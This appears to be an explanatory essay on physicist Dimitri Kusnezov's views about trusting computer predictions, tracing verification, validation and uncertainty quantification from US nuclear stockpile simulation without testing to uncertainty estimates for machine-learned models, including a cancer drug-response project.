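# Dimitri Kusnezov on trust, uncertainty and validation of AI for high-consequence decisions

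## Nuclear weapons without testing, and what simulation had to prove

Dimitri Kusnezov is an American theoretical physicist and former government official who has written and lectured on how far decision makers can trust computer predictions, first from physics simulations and later from artificial intelligence. He taught at Yale for about a decade, then in 2001 joined the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. He directed its simulation programme, Advanced Simulation and Computing, from 2003 and became the agency's chief scientist in 2010. In late 2018 he became the Energy Department's first Deputy Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence and Technology. He was under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security from September 2022 to January 2025. He then joined the Nuclear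 Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological dangers. NTI announced his appointment in *Announcing FutureSafe*, an undated notice about its new programme on AI and emerging technology. He discussed the programme in December 2025 on the NatSec Tech podcast, in *Dimitri Kusnezov on the Opportunities at the Intersection of AI*. NTI now lists his biography, *Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD*, under former staff.

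Kusnezov's ideas about trust took shape in his work on nuclear weapons. In *The New Frontier of Computational Science*, his November 2007 slides for an Energy Department advisory committee, he said the field's biggest challenge was "developing the methodology to define our trust in predictions". The weapons programme had faced that challenge early because it could no longer conduct nuclear tests, the most direct way to check its computers' predictions.

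### The end of testing

Congress voted for a pause in US nuclear tests in 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed it into law that October, and later administrations kept extending it. Until then, according to NNSA's *Advanced Simulation & Computing Roadmap* (2006), designers calculated how a device would behave, exploded one underground, adjusted the code to fit the result and calculated again. Most of the calculations were one-dimensional, meaning that they treated the weapon as a perfect sphere in which only distance from the centre mattered. Such crude calculations were acceptable because designers could rely on nuclear testing, which Kusnezov's article *How Big Can You Think?* (2007) calls the "final arbiter".

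During the pause in testing, the government could no longer settle questions about its weapons by exploding one, but it still had to vouch for them. Every year the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must receive a certification that the stockpile is safe, reliable and secure. The stockpile stewardship programme keeps it in that condition without nuclear explosions, and in the slides Kusnezov put the programme's central question as "Can you guarantee not having to test again?" Besides running simulations, the laboratories take weapons apart to inspect them and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Each inspection or experiment covers only part of the weapon or part of the physics. In his foreword to the roadmap, Kusnezov argued that simulation is the only way to combine the results.

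Simulating old weapons was harder than designing new ones had been. During the testing era the United States replaced its weapons within their design lifetime, typically 10 to 15 years, so nobody studied ageing, according to slides by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012). A weapon that stays in service for decades may corrode or crack, and its radioactive materials damage themselves. A crack does not run evenly around a sphere, so the one-dimensional shortcut fails and the code has to represent the device in three dimensions, in very fine detail. The relevant sizes span about 15 orders of magnitude, which the White House budget office, in *Detailed Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2007), compared to the range from the thickness of a human hair to the distance of the Sun. Refurbishment also moves a weapon away from the tested design, because it introduces new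 parts and materials.

Kusnezov has since argued that the United States lost less by ending nuclear tests than people suppose. His explainer of November 2025, NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, points out that past tests used specially instrumented devices rather than deployed weapons, that designers usually planned them to succeed rather than to find where a device would fail, and that a test showed whether a device worked but little about how or why. He concluded that the United States understands its weapons better now than when it tested them. The explainer appeared a month after President Trump said he had ordered testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries, a statement that Schneider (2025) quotes with approval in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*. Kusnezov's points about what tests could not show seem right to methodologists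 of simulation generally, but a test still has the advantage that a real explosion includes any physics the designers forgot to put in the simulation.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

A simulation can go wrong in several places, and the laboratories have a separate name for the check on each. Verification is checking that the program solves its equations correctly. An engineer verifying a program that predicts how fast a hot steel plate cools might run it on a plate simple enough to solve exactly by hand, then compare the two answers. Validation is checking against experiment that the model describes the real system well enough for its intended use. To validate the program, the engineer would heat an actual plate and measure its temperature as it cools. The program could pass verification but fail validation if its equations leave out the draught in the workshop.

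Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means estimating how wrong a prediction may be and what could cause the error. If the engineer knows the plate's starting temperature only to within ten degrees, she can run the program across that range and report the spread of cooling times along with the best estimate. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation. Plates off one production line differ slightly in thickness, for example, and knowing the average more precisely does not tell her how thick the next one will be. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If nobody has measured how well a new alloy conducts heat, a day of laboratory measurements could reduce the uncertainty.

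Weapons work mixes the two and makes both hard to determine. Kusnezov wrote in the 2007 article that for most problems of this sort, nobody can run a full-scale experiment to validate the conclusion. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which smaller experiments, at what scale, would reduce the uncertainty most. He did not think the methods for this existed yet, and called for a decade of investment in them.

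The November 2007 slides break the difficulty into three issues: describing the uncertainties that go into a simulation, carrying them through the code to the result, and working out what part tuning should play.

To describe the inputs to weapons calculations, NNSA planned to have by 2008 a ranked list of the major parameters and modelling options, each with its feasible range and distribution. The ranking would reflect how strongly the result responds to each item and how much that matters. Epistemic uncertainties, which come from a lack of knowledge, are harder to describe. Measuring plates can give a distribution for their thickness, but a range for a quantity that nobody has measured under the right conditions rests on expert judgement, and everything calculated from that range depends on the same judgement.

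Carrying the uncertainties through the code has a textbook answer in easy cases. If a result y depends on inputs x₁ to xₙ whose uncertainties σ₁ to σₙ are small and independent, then approximately

σ_y² = (∂y/∂x₁)²σ₁² + … + (∂y/∂xₙ)²σₙ²

so that each input counts in proportion to how sharply the result responds to it. Two contributions of 3 and 4 combine to 5. If the two errors always push in the same direction they combine to 7, so the analyst has to know how the errors are related as well as how large they are. Weapons codes are far from the easy case. They are strongly nonlinear, and some of their uncertainties, such as the choice between two rival equations for the same material, are not numbers that anyone can nudge up and down.

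The usual way round the formula is to run the code many times with different inputs and look at the spread, which takes a lot of computing. Hoang (2021), in *Applying HPC and AI/ML Capabilities for Stockpile Stewardship Mission*, slides by a later director of the same programme, estimated that verification, validation and UQ increase the computing needed roughly a thousandfold. In 2006 NNSA still described combining uncertainties as "an evolving science" and set 2014 as the date for a working process. It also aimed to cut its overall prediction error bars by 20 per cent by 2012 and by another 20 per cent by 2017, which would make them 36 per cent narrower than in 2006.

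### Tuning, and the plan to do without it

Tuning is adjusting a simulation's parameters until it matches known data. Kusnezov calls this "calibration" in his slides, and weapons scientists call the adjustable parameters "knobs". The codes need knobs because some processes inside a weapon have no model derived from basic physics. The National Academies explain that the codes use a simplified description of these processes, and designers set its parameters to match experiments.

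A code can match a test because one error cancels another. Suppose that two processes, A and B, truly contribute 60 and 40 to a result of 100. A code that wrongly computes 70 for A will still match the test exactly if a designer lowers B to 30. If ageing then halves B's contribution, the true result falls to 80 but the code gives 85, and no one could have foreseen the gap from the old data. NNSA called these "compensating errors" and acknowledged that they can mask reality.

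Tuning also makes estimates of a code's error unreliable. A code is normally judged by how far its results differ from test data, but the designers had adjusted these codes until the differences disappeared. NNSA concluded that it could not give credible error bars on that basis. Tuned codes remained useful between known tests and for small steps beyond them. But ageing weapons require extrapolating a little further each year, and in its ten-year strategy for the programme, NNSA described extrapolation with such tools as "certainly perilous".

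Under the roadmap, scientists would therefore replace the knobs with physics-based models and keep the old test data for checking predictions instead of tuning the codes. A schematic chart shows the uncertainty of the tuned codes growing as weapons age while that of the physics-based models shrinks. NNSA's term for where the curves cross was the "point of sustainability". Kusnezov had created the Predictive Capability Framework in 2006 to plan the science behind the shift. It tied experiments, simulation and the refurbishment of weapons to a common schedule. The Energy Department's budget request for fiscal 2011, *Advanced Simulation and Computing Campaign*, describes the framework as an integrated roadmap.

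The public documents number the four major knobs but don't name them. NNSA scheduled replacements for 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018, and Kusnezov told the committee that all four would be gone by 2018. Other documents of the time differ on the end date. An insert to the roadmap, *Computational Weapons Science and Simulation*, gives 2016 for the last knob, and the budget office's assessment gives 2018 in its table and 2015 in its text. The same table shows 8 per cent progress achieved in 2007 and targets of 25 per cent for 2009 and 50 per cent for 2012, which are consistent with replacing one of the four knobs by 2009 and two by 2012.

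NNSA does not seem to have announced that it met the target, and the available evidence suggests that it did not. In a 2013 review of the weapons laboratories, the National Academies reported that the code developers acknowledged they could not yet robustly predict several key phenomena without tuning to particular experiments. These included the flow of energy and boost, in which a small amount of fusion fuel raises the yield of the fission stage. Under the 2006 schedule, two of the four knobs should already have been gone by then. The committee also found that the team behind each large code at Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives, had shrunk from about 25 full-time posts in the mid-2000s to about 17. Eight years after the review, Hoang still showed tuned codes evolving into predictive ones, on a chart that ran to 2025. This does not prove that all four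 knobs remained after 2018, and much of the relevant work is secret. But I would not cite the programme as one that has finished replacing tuning with prediction.

According to the 2013 review, laboratory staff had compared three influences on a simulated implosion: the parameter values within a model, the choice of model, and numerical choices such as the fineness of the grid. All three mattered, but the parameter values mattered least. Early UQ had concentrated on those values, so it had left out much of the uncertainty. The committee also learned that switching to a more modern equation of state, the formula that relates a material's pressure to its density and temperature, had made the results less accurate. This could have happened if errors in the old equation had been offsetting errors elsewhere in the simulation, but the staff suspected the new equation itself and went back to re-examine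 it.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories use quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to judge a weapon from uncertain predictions. Analysts pick a quantity that must stay above some threshold for the weapon to work. The margin M is the distance between the best estimate and the threshold, and U is the uncertainty in that distance. The higher the ratio M/U, the more comfortably the margin covers the uncertainty. The National Academies have published a separate evaluation of the method.

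In a made-up example, the threshold is 100 and the estimate is 130, so the margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 15, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, and the weapon passes. If the uncertainty is 35, the ratio is about 0.86, and the analysts can no longer rule out a true value below the threshold, even though their best estimate is still 130.

Engineers can improve a poor ratio either through better simulation or by changing the weapon so that it sits further from the threshold. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites a 2002 report that listed six measures for maintaining the stockpile without tests, including raising the margins of primaries, the fission stages that set off the rest of the weapon. For the W88, a submarine missile warhead, simulations showed that a simple engineering fix could increase the yield margin and avoid the cost of remanufacturing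 the warhead, which NNSA counted among the programme's savings.

A single ratio doesn't show several of the decisions behind it. One is what U stands for. Suppose the margin is 30 and U is 15, which gives a ratio of 2. If 15 is a firm outer limit, failure is impossible, but if it is one standard deviation of a bell curve, there is still about a 2 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. Another decision is how to combine sources of uncertainty. Suppose parameter values contribute 15 and the choice of model contributes 20. If analysts treat the two as independent, they combine to 25 and the weapon passes with a ratio of 1.2. If analysts add them, the total is 35 and the same weapon fails with a ratio of about 0.86.

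The most serious omission is any error that nobody has listed. Suppose the code lacks a process that lowers the true value by 20. The real margin is then 10, not 30, but the analysts still report a ratio of 2 because U contains only the uncertainties they thought to include. A well-chosen experiment might reveal the mistake, but varying the parameters more thoroughly would not. This is why Kusnezov called the connection to experiment "vital" on the same slide that set out the three UQ issues.

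The ratio doesn't measure how carefully anyone looked for such errors, so a decision maker also needs to know about the work behind it. In October 2007 Sandia, the weapons laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts, produced a scale for this, the *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007). It grades a simulation effort on six elements: fidelity to the system's geometry, quality of the physics and material models, verification of the code, verification of the particular solution, validation, and UQ together with an analysis of which inputs matter most. Each element gets a level from 0, where there is little or no assessment and the work relies on personal judgement, to 3, where assessment is formal and independent outside reviewers have done essentially all of it.

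The Sandia group had seen colleagues trust a simulation because its physics was more detailed than a rival's or because of who ran it, and the scale is meant to counter both habits. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against combining the scores into one number, because a high score on one element can then hide a neglected one. If managers insist on a summary, the group wants the lowest score reported with the average and the highest. They also say that the levels describe the maturity of the simulation effort and do not establish that its predictions are accurate enough for the decision at hand.

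## When a prediction can be trusted for a serious decision

Kusnezov thought the difficulty extended beyond weapons. In his 2007 article, he expected simulation to guide decisions about energy, climate, disease and security, and argued that scientists had no settled way to judge how far to trust it. He began with an old physicists' joke about a theorist who is asked why a table is stable. The theorist works out the cases of one leg and infinitely many legs, then spends the rest of a career on three. Universities reward this kind of depth, and Kusnezov thought it prepared scientists badly for questions that cross several fields.

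### Two classes of problem

Kusnezov starts by dividing simulation problems into two classes. Well-posed problems have known equations and a precise question, so the researcher worries mainly about the computation. In his November 2007 slides, he described them as problems for which "a mathematical theory of error exists".

Kusnezov's example is quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons. Physicists cannot solve its equations by hand, so they compute on a grid of points that stands in for space and time. The grid makes the answer slightly wrong, but in a typical scheme, halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. If a calculation gives 104 on a coarse grid and 101 on one twice as fine, the physicist can infer that the error fell from 4 to 1 and that the exact answer is about 100. The calculation also uses random sampling, and taking four times as many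 independent samples halves the sampling error. Some problems of this kind still can't be solved with the available methods, but where the methods work, physicists can derive the error bar mathematically.

Decision problems begin with something that a government or company needs to know, usually by a certain date, such as how ageing will affect the weapons stockpile or how global warming will affect the economy. No single set of equations describes such questions, and often there is nothing precise to measure. Kusnezov's example was whether the United States could guarantee never having to test a weapon again. That question contains no quantity to compute, so nobody can refine a grid until the answer stops changing. Someone first has to translate it into questions about which parts might fail, how much margin each has, and what would oblige a president to order a test. Each translation takes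 judgement that no theory of error covers.

Kusnezov then claimed that decision problems matter most to society, that researchers have no clear technical approach to assessing the uncertainties in them, and that leaders who accept the results blindly can go badly astray. If he was right, faster computers would not solve the problem, and the main need would be methods for establishing trust. He told the advisory committee that even uncertainty quantification was not ready for problems spanning several disciplines. The mathematicians Babuška and Oden had come to a similar view in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006). They thought researchers could verify codes with high confidence, but that validation was the major bottleneck.

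The claim about missing methods seems sound, but the two classes of prediction are less distinct than Kusnezov made them. His slides list National Hurricane Center forecasts among everyday predictions, although these forecasts are urgent and lives depend on them. Forecasters know how large their errors usually are, largely because they compare their forecasts with what the storms did. The stockpile question has neither a theory of error nor past outcomes to check against, and the lack of outcomes may be the greater problem. Kusnezov was also hardly a neutral judge of the remedy, since he recommended large teams from many disciplines working for years on one problem, which was how his own programme worked.

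### Goodyear's tyres

Kusnezov used the tyre maker Goodyear, which had worked with Sandia since 1993, to show that simulation could pay off in business. During a financial crisis, he wrote, Goodyear's leaders demanded a distinctive new product in under 12 months. Engineers designed the tyre with software that simulated cornering, braking and hitting bumps on wet, dry and icy roads. Kusnezov reported that Goodyear's costs as a share of sales fell by 2.6 per cent in the year the first fully simulated tyres went on sale, and that its research costs for tyre testing and design fell by 25 per cent. A new tyre reached the market in as little as nine months instead of two years. Sales rose from $15 billion in 2003 to $20 billion in 2005.

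In its 2005 annual report, Goodyear gave almost the same sales figures but attributed much of the growth to other causes. Adding two affiliates to the accounts contributed about $1.2 billion in 2004, and exchange rates contributed about $500 million. Over the two years, sales rose 31 per cent in dollars, while the number of tyres sold rose only 6 per cent. Higher prices and a more expensive mix of products added another $760 million or so in 2004, and the new tyre, a premium product, may well have contributed to that increase.

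The cost figures need similar care. Kusnezov's 2.6 per cent is probably the fall in the cost of goods sold from 82.7 to 80.1 per cent of sales in 2004, but that fall also reflects job cuts and the price of rubber. Total research spending rose from $339 million to $364 million. The 25 per cent may come from a figure that also appears in the Council on Competitiveness' *Goodyear Puts the Rubber to the Road with High Performance Computing* (2009), which reports that building and testing tyres fell from 40 to 15 per cent of the research, design, engineering and quality budget. That is a drop of 25 percentage points, but if the budget stayed the same, spending on building and testing fell by much more than 25 per cent.

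Even if every sale were due to simulation, the sales would be weaker evidence than validation. A tyre can sell because of its price or advertising, and a good engineer can fix a design based on a poor simulation. Customers never compare the pressure the software predicted under the tread with the pressure on a real road. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Computational Analysis Tools for Goodyear Assurance Tires* (2008), an award nomination, Goodyear did make such comparisons, and its full-scale tyre tests confirmed the software's accuracy. These tests are the best reason to trust the software, but nobody can run their equivalent on a warhead. Sandia used the same capabilities to model ageing O-rings and the curing of plastics in neutron generators, so the tyre tests lend some support to its work on non-nuclear parts, though they have little bearing on simulations of a nuclear explosion.

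Goodyear also kept testing real tyres. Sandia Lab News (2021) described a later virtual test machine that reduced the need for physical tests. Kusnezov's other business example is an oil field that Chevron found in the Gulf of Mexico with the help of simulated seismic imaging. Drilling checks such a prediction directly, but he picked this example because it succeeded, and a fair test of the method would also count the dry wells.

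### Trust in an emergency

Kusnezov (2021), in *Frontier of Scientific Innovation & Our Energy Future*, kept the two classes and added observations about people. He marked these slides as his own views, not the Energy Department's. Trust in the role and value of science, he wrote, is "personal and experientially rooted". This is true of scientists too, who have disagreed for centuries about whether to reason from experiment or from theory. He also observed that science usually moves more slowly than the decisions it should inform, that adding scientists is not necessarily the solution, and that some questions do not suit a scientific answer. He wanted scientists to ask whether they had the right question, whether the right people were asking it, and whether they were in a position to answer.

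If trust grows out of experience, an official may ignore a sound error bar or believe a bad one. This complicates the 2007 argument that better methods would define how much to trust a prediction. Such methods can establish how much trust a prediction deserves, but they can't ensure that officials act accordingly.

The slides list about ten emergencies as successes, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Gulf oil spill, but do not show what modelling contributed to each. For Columbia the record is mixed. Foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. While the crew was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a model intended for small debris such as ice. According to Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* (2003), the foam was 400 times larger than the standard piece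 in Boeing's database, and the engineer responsible had used Crater only twice before. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. The accident board criticised managers for their lack of concern about the many uncertainties. It also found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for judging debris damage, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now.

Modelling did better in the investigation. More than 30 Sandia researchers worked on it for five months, making heavy use of computers and codes from the weapons simulation programme, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia aids NASA in Columbia accident investigation*. They predicted that foam would do little harm to the tiles under the wing but could pierce the carbon panels along its front edge. Other engineers remained sceptical until a test team fired foam at a full-scale mock-up and blew a 16-inch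 hole in a panel. This is Sandia's account of its own work, but the board independently concluded that foam had critically damaged the front edge.

The episode fits Kusnezov's observations better than it fits his list of successes. The simulations helped explain the accident, but only months after the 16-day flight during which someone might have used them. The sceptics changed their minds when they saw the hole. A better model might not have changed what managers did during the flight, either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme was mostly concerned about the foam's effect on the launch schedule rather than on the vehicle in orbit.

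### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

Some philosophers and earth scientists think Kusnezov was asking for the impossible. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Much of their evidence came from groundwater models, including those used to assess a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They objected to an Energy Department definition of validation as establishing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

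In their view, verifying something means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently known to be correct. The mathematics inside a program may meet this condition, but a model of an aquifer does not, because it depends on measurements from a limited number of places, averages out the fine structure of the rock, and rests on assumptions that may fail at a new site.

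Agreement with data does not prove a model right, because a wrong model can also match the data. Two different models can give the same output, and errors can cancel, as they did in the tuned weapons codes. Some hydrologists tune a model on half of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and her colleagues objected that the test usually fails and the modellers then adjust the model again, so the second half of the data becomes part of the tuning. They also cited a review of five studies of old groundwater forecasts, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. They concluded that observations can at best confirm a model by degrees, and thought the same was probably true of many economic and AI models.

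The usual reply is that engineers never meant validation in this sense. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, called the claim that validation is impossible "hardly news", since statisticians have long known that no test can prove a hypothesis true. Two of the group worked at Los Alamos, and the paper defines validation by a model's intended use, as the weapons laboratories do. In their view, trust builds up test by test, depending on how well the model predicts each result, and a new kind of experiment counts for more than a repeat of an old one.

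The philosopher Angela Potochnik, in a passage that appears in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), considers an assumption acceptable if its departure from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the model and the model's purpose. Treating a warhead as a perfect sphere was acceptable only while nuclear tests could catch the errors. Similarly, Crater may have been good enough for small pieces of ice, but that didn't justify trusting it on a large piece of foam.

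Oreskes and her colleagues had anticipated this reply. If a model need only be adequate for showing that a waste site meets the regulations, they asked who has checked that the regulations are adequate. And if the model cannot meet the standard, analysts may be tempted to relax it. This warning is fair, but it does not rule out validation. It means that somebody other than the modellers should decide what the model will be used for and how much error is tolerable before anyone sees how its predictions compare with experiment.

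With that condition, the two sides hold similar positions, since both think evidence supports a model only by degrees. It is harder to determine how far that support extends. In a companion paper, *Algorithm for Model Validation*, Sornette's group conceded that a radically different experiment might undermine the trust already built, and called any convergence "inherently local". This is a particular worry for a stockpile that keeps ageing.

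### Outcomes that nobody has listed

A decision maker would like those degrees of support as probabilities, but assigning probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) explain how decision theorists distinguish risk, ambiguity and uncertainty. Under risk, all the possible outcomes and their chances are known, as in roulette. Under ambiguity, the chances are unknown but knowable, as with an urn whose red and black balls nobody has counted. Under uncertainty, in this narrow sense, the possible outcomes themselves are neither known nor knowable. Weapons scientists use "uncertainty" more broadly, and much of what they call epistemic uncertainty would count as ambiguity here.

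The standard rule for choosing under risk is to pick the action with the highest expected utility,

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its value to the decision maker. The probabilities must add up to 1, so an outcome missing from the list in effect gets a probability of zero. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the rule, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it where the outcomes are not all known.

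Suppose analysts calculate that a weapon has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, but there is a 5 per cent chance they have missed something important. If they have, the true chance of failure could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. The overall chance is then between about 0.1 and 5.1 per cent, and further work on the original 0.1 per cent will hardly narrow that range. The 5 per cent is itself a guess. The calculated probability is still useful, for example for comparing two designs that share the same possible omissions, but it is correct only if the analysts have missed nothing important.

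Some missing outcomes are easier to find than the definitions suggest. Before the Columbia accident, NASA had studied foam damage to the tiles extensively but had done almost no research on the wing's front edge, a board member told the Los Angeles Times (*Tests Shed Light on Columbia Damage*). A few months of tests after the accident revealed the danger, so it could have been found earlier. This strongly supports Kusnezov's emphasis on experiment, especially experiments unlike those the modellers have already run.

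A better probability doesn't help with outcomes that nobody can list in advance, but Benk and Sokol point out that people have other ways to cope, such as following a fixed rule or moving in small steps. Annual certification resembles moving in small steps, because the laboratories can revise their judgement the next year. No simulation, however good, could support a guarantee of never having to test again, because the guarantee would have to cover every future defect, replacement part and change of policy. Engineers can still widen a weapon's margins, which gives some protection against errors they have not thought of.

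## Why learned models lack reliable error estimates

By about 2015, Kusnezov was looking for ways to combine simulation with artificial intelligence, which made the question of trust harder. A weapons code contains known physics, so analysts can ask how sure they are of each part. A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting data, and people often use such models because nobody can write down the physics.

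### Starting from equations or from data

In his 2021 slides, Kusnezov called learning from data the "opposite" of traditional model-based prediction. He wrote that scientists use it when they have plenty of data containing patterns but do not know the mathematical relationships behind them.

An engineer simulating how a hot steel plate cools starts from the law of heat flow and supplies the plate's thickness and conductivity. Someone who lacks that law but has cooling records for ten thousand plates could fit a neural network instead. A computer would adjust the network's many numbers, called weights, until its output matched the recorded cooling times. Both approaches may predict well, but the engineer can also measure conductivity separately, put a range on it and calculate how that range affects the prediction. The weights can't be measured separately because they don't correspond to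 anything in the plate. Edmon Begoli, who wrote two papers on the subject with Kusnezov, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory in an interview that "the absence of theory" was the hardest part of applying uncertainty quantification to medical AI.

Some scientists describe computing as a third pillar of science beside theory and experiment. Kusnezov counted "just two pillars", treating supercomputers as a way to work out more complex theories and AI as a way to find more in experimental data. By contrast, *Cognitive Simulation* (Spears, 2020), a set of slides from the Livermore weapons laboratory, called machine learning a "new pillar". If a learned model is an extension of experiment, it can be trusted only within the range of the measurements behind it, and using it elsewhere takes some theory. Kusnezov placed uncertainty quantification (UQ) where theory and experiment meet, with learned models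 supplementing theory and simulations filling gaps in the measurements.

### Two complaints about uncertainty

In slides marked as his own views, *The AI/BD/HPC Technology Intersection & Precision Medicine*, Kusnezov (2018) wrote that there were "no methods" for uncertainty quantification (UQ) and AI. Taken literally, this was too strong. *Precision Medicine as an Accelerator for Next Generation Cognitive Supercomputing* (Begoli, Brase and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, uses a UQ method to predict the effects of cancer drugs. It says more carefully that UQ for machine learning has no mathematical basis, and that researchers cannot analyse how uncertainty propagates through a deep neural network. Methods existed, but the field lacked good grounds for believing their error bars.

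In *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* (2019), Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov argue that medical AI needs a "principled and formal" discipline of uncertainty quantification, "just as we have seen" in stockpile stewardship. This is the closest Kusnezov came to holding AI to the standard of the weapons programme, though the paper calls for a comparable discipline rather than the same tests, and only for medicine. Begoli told the interviewer that medical AI was "very far behind" and that one goal of the paper was to suggest that the Energy Department's laboratories should lead the work. The laboratories had the experience, but they also stood to gain from that role.

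Kusnezov also complained that uncertainty quantification (UQ) for ordinary simulation had become "dated". Analysts put the equations on a grid, run a code that always gives the same output for the same input, and only then add tools to estimate the uncertainty. One such tool is Latin hypercube sampling, in which the analyst divides the range of each uncertain input into, say, ten slices and chooses ten runs so that every slice of every input appears exactly once. With three inputs, ten runs cover each input's full range, whereas trying every combination of slices would take a thousand.

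Begoli and colleagues call UQ of this kind a "mathematical afterthought". They argue that comparing simulation and experiment at selected points was reasonable when simulations were much more detailed than experiments, but that both can now produce petabytes of data. One example is laser fusion, in which lasers crush a small capsule of fuel. According to Spears, researchers traditionally compared a few numbers, such as the neutron yield and the temperature, even though the experiments also produced X-ray images. Adding the images halved the uncertainty in part of the analysis.

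Estimating uncertainty afterwards is not a mistake in itself, but it misses any error that all the runs share. A fuller comparison with experiment might reveal such an error. This seems the best argument for Kusnezov's complaint, which he repeated almost unchanged in 2021.

### Is the problem too hard for computers?

Both sets of slides also argue for a new approach on the grounds that identifying a system's equations from data is "NP-hard", however precise the data. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no choices have about a million combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion.

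Kusnezov's wording nearly matches the abstract of a 2012 paper by Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf, which Begoli and colleagues cite. The paper's proof concerns a narrower question than the slides suggest: whether random switching at a constant rate, with no memory of the past, could produce an observed pattern of changes. For example, an observer might check a machine once a day and find that it switches between on and off from one day to the next with probability 0.2. Random switching could produce that pattern at a rate of about 0.26 switches a day. It could not produce a probability of 0.9, because a machine switching at random is never more likely than not to be in the opposite state a day later. Testing this takes a line of algebra when there are two states, but Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf proved that the general problem, with any number of states, is NP-hard, and so is its quantum version.

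NP-hardness proofs concern the worst case, so they are strong evidence that no method is fast on every possible input. The inputs scientists actually meet may still be easy, and a good approximation may be possible. *More on the NP-hardness of inferring dynamics* (2012), a blog post about the paper, argues that the result does not doom theoretical physics. It explains that for small systems, researchers can use the result itself to infer a very nearly correct description. The bloggers also suspected that the problem is manageable for isolated quantum systems with the mostly local forces common in physics, if the experimenter can choose when to measure.

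The step from this result to UQ is weaker still. Begoli and colleagues say it is "likely" that UQ belongs to the same class of problems, but they offer no proof. The two tasks also differ, since weapons scientists usually start with equations and want to know how wrong the answers are. Kusnezov's remedy does not depend on the claim and would be worth trying even if UQ turned out to be easy. He and his co-authors hoped that physical models could guide machine learning in the way that rules of thumb guide a chess program through more positions than it could search.

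### A loop between simulation and measurement

The remedy is to use simulation, measurement and learning to correct one another. Researchers train a model on simulated and measured data and identify where its predictions are least certain. They then run the experiment or simulation that should most improve those predictions, retrain the model and repeat. Computer scientists call this active learning. In Kusnezov's 2021 slides, the process ends in "actionable predictions (with confidence margins)".

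Spears describes part of such a loop for laser fusion. Livermore researchers trained a network on simulated implosions, then retrained it with far less data from real ones. Comparing the network before and after retraining shows how far the simulation departs from reality under different conditions. The retrained network matched the experiments better than the original simulations did.

However, retraining on experiments resembles the tuning that the weapons programme spent years trying to eliminate. A large network has many more adjustable parameters than a weapons code, and it can also match old results through errors that cancel. Researchers can detect this only by testing the network on experiments kept out of its training. Spears warned that "existing uncertainty analyses are uncalibrated", meaning that the stated confidence did not match how often the predictions proved right. He wanted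 to validate the uncertainty estimates themselves against test data.

Machine learning is easier to trust when it is used more modestly. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can AI help fast track advanced fuels for nuclear reactors?* (2025) describes work on uranium dioxide, a reactor fuel that slowly deforms in use. Researchers used machine learning to build a surrogate, a fast imitation of a physics-based model, and ran it millions of times to find which parameters best fitted the measurements. They can check the surrogate against the original model. They also traced the scatter in past experiments, which might have seemed random, to tiny differences in the fuel's chemical composition that better measurements could determine.

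### The cancer drug project

Kusnezov wanted to try the new approach in a field with plenty of data and no long-established codes to defend, and chose medicine. The Energy Department and the National Cancer Institute formally set up a joint programme in 2016. One of its projects tried to predict how tumours respond to drugs, using data from cell lines (cancer cells kept growing in laboratory dishes) and from human tumours transplanted into mice. According to Kusnezov's 2018 slides, the project's aims included putting quantitative limits on the predictions and recommending experiments to improve them.

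Early scores were high, with *AI Meets Exascale Computing* (Bhattacharya, Brettin and colleagues, 2019) reporting that a model for pairs of drugs explained over 94 per cent of the variation in tumour response. The researchers obtained this figure by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of a dataset and predicting it from the rest, so the test cases came from the same source as the training data. *A cross-study analysis of drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (2021) compared five datasets and found that tests within one study typically overestimate performance on another. One reason is that studies measure cell survival in different ways. Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), who include several of the project's original researchers, tested six models across five datasets in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*. Performance dropped substantially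 on unseen datasets, and no model was consistently the best.

The project estimated uncertainty using dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Begoli and colleagues also switched units off when making predictions, so repeated runs gave different answers, and they took the spread of those answers as a measure of uncertainty. By 2019 the project was running more than 30 billion predictions from 450 of its best models, partly to learn whether the models with the best uncertainty estimates also performed best across studies.

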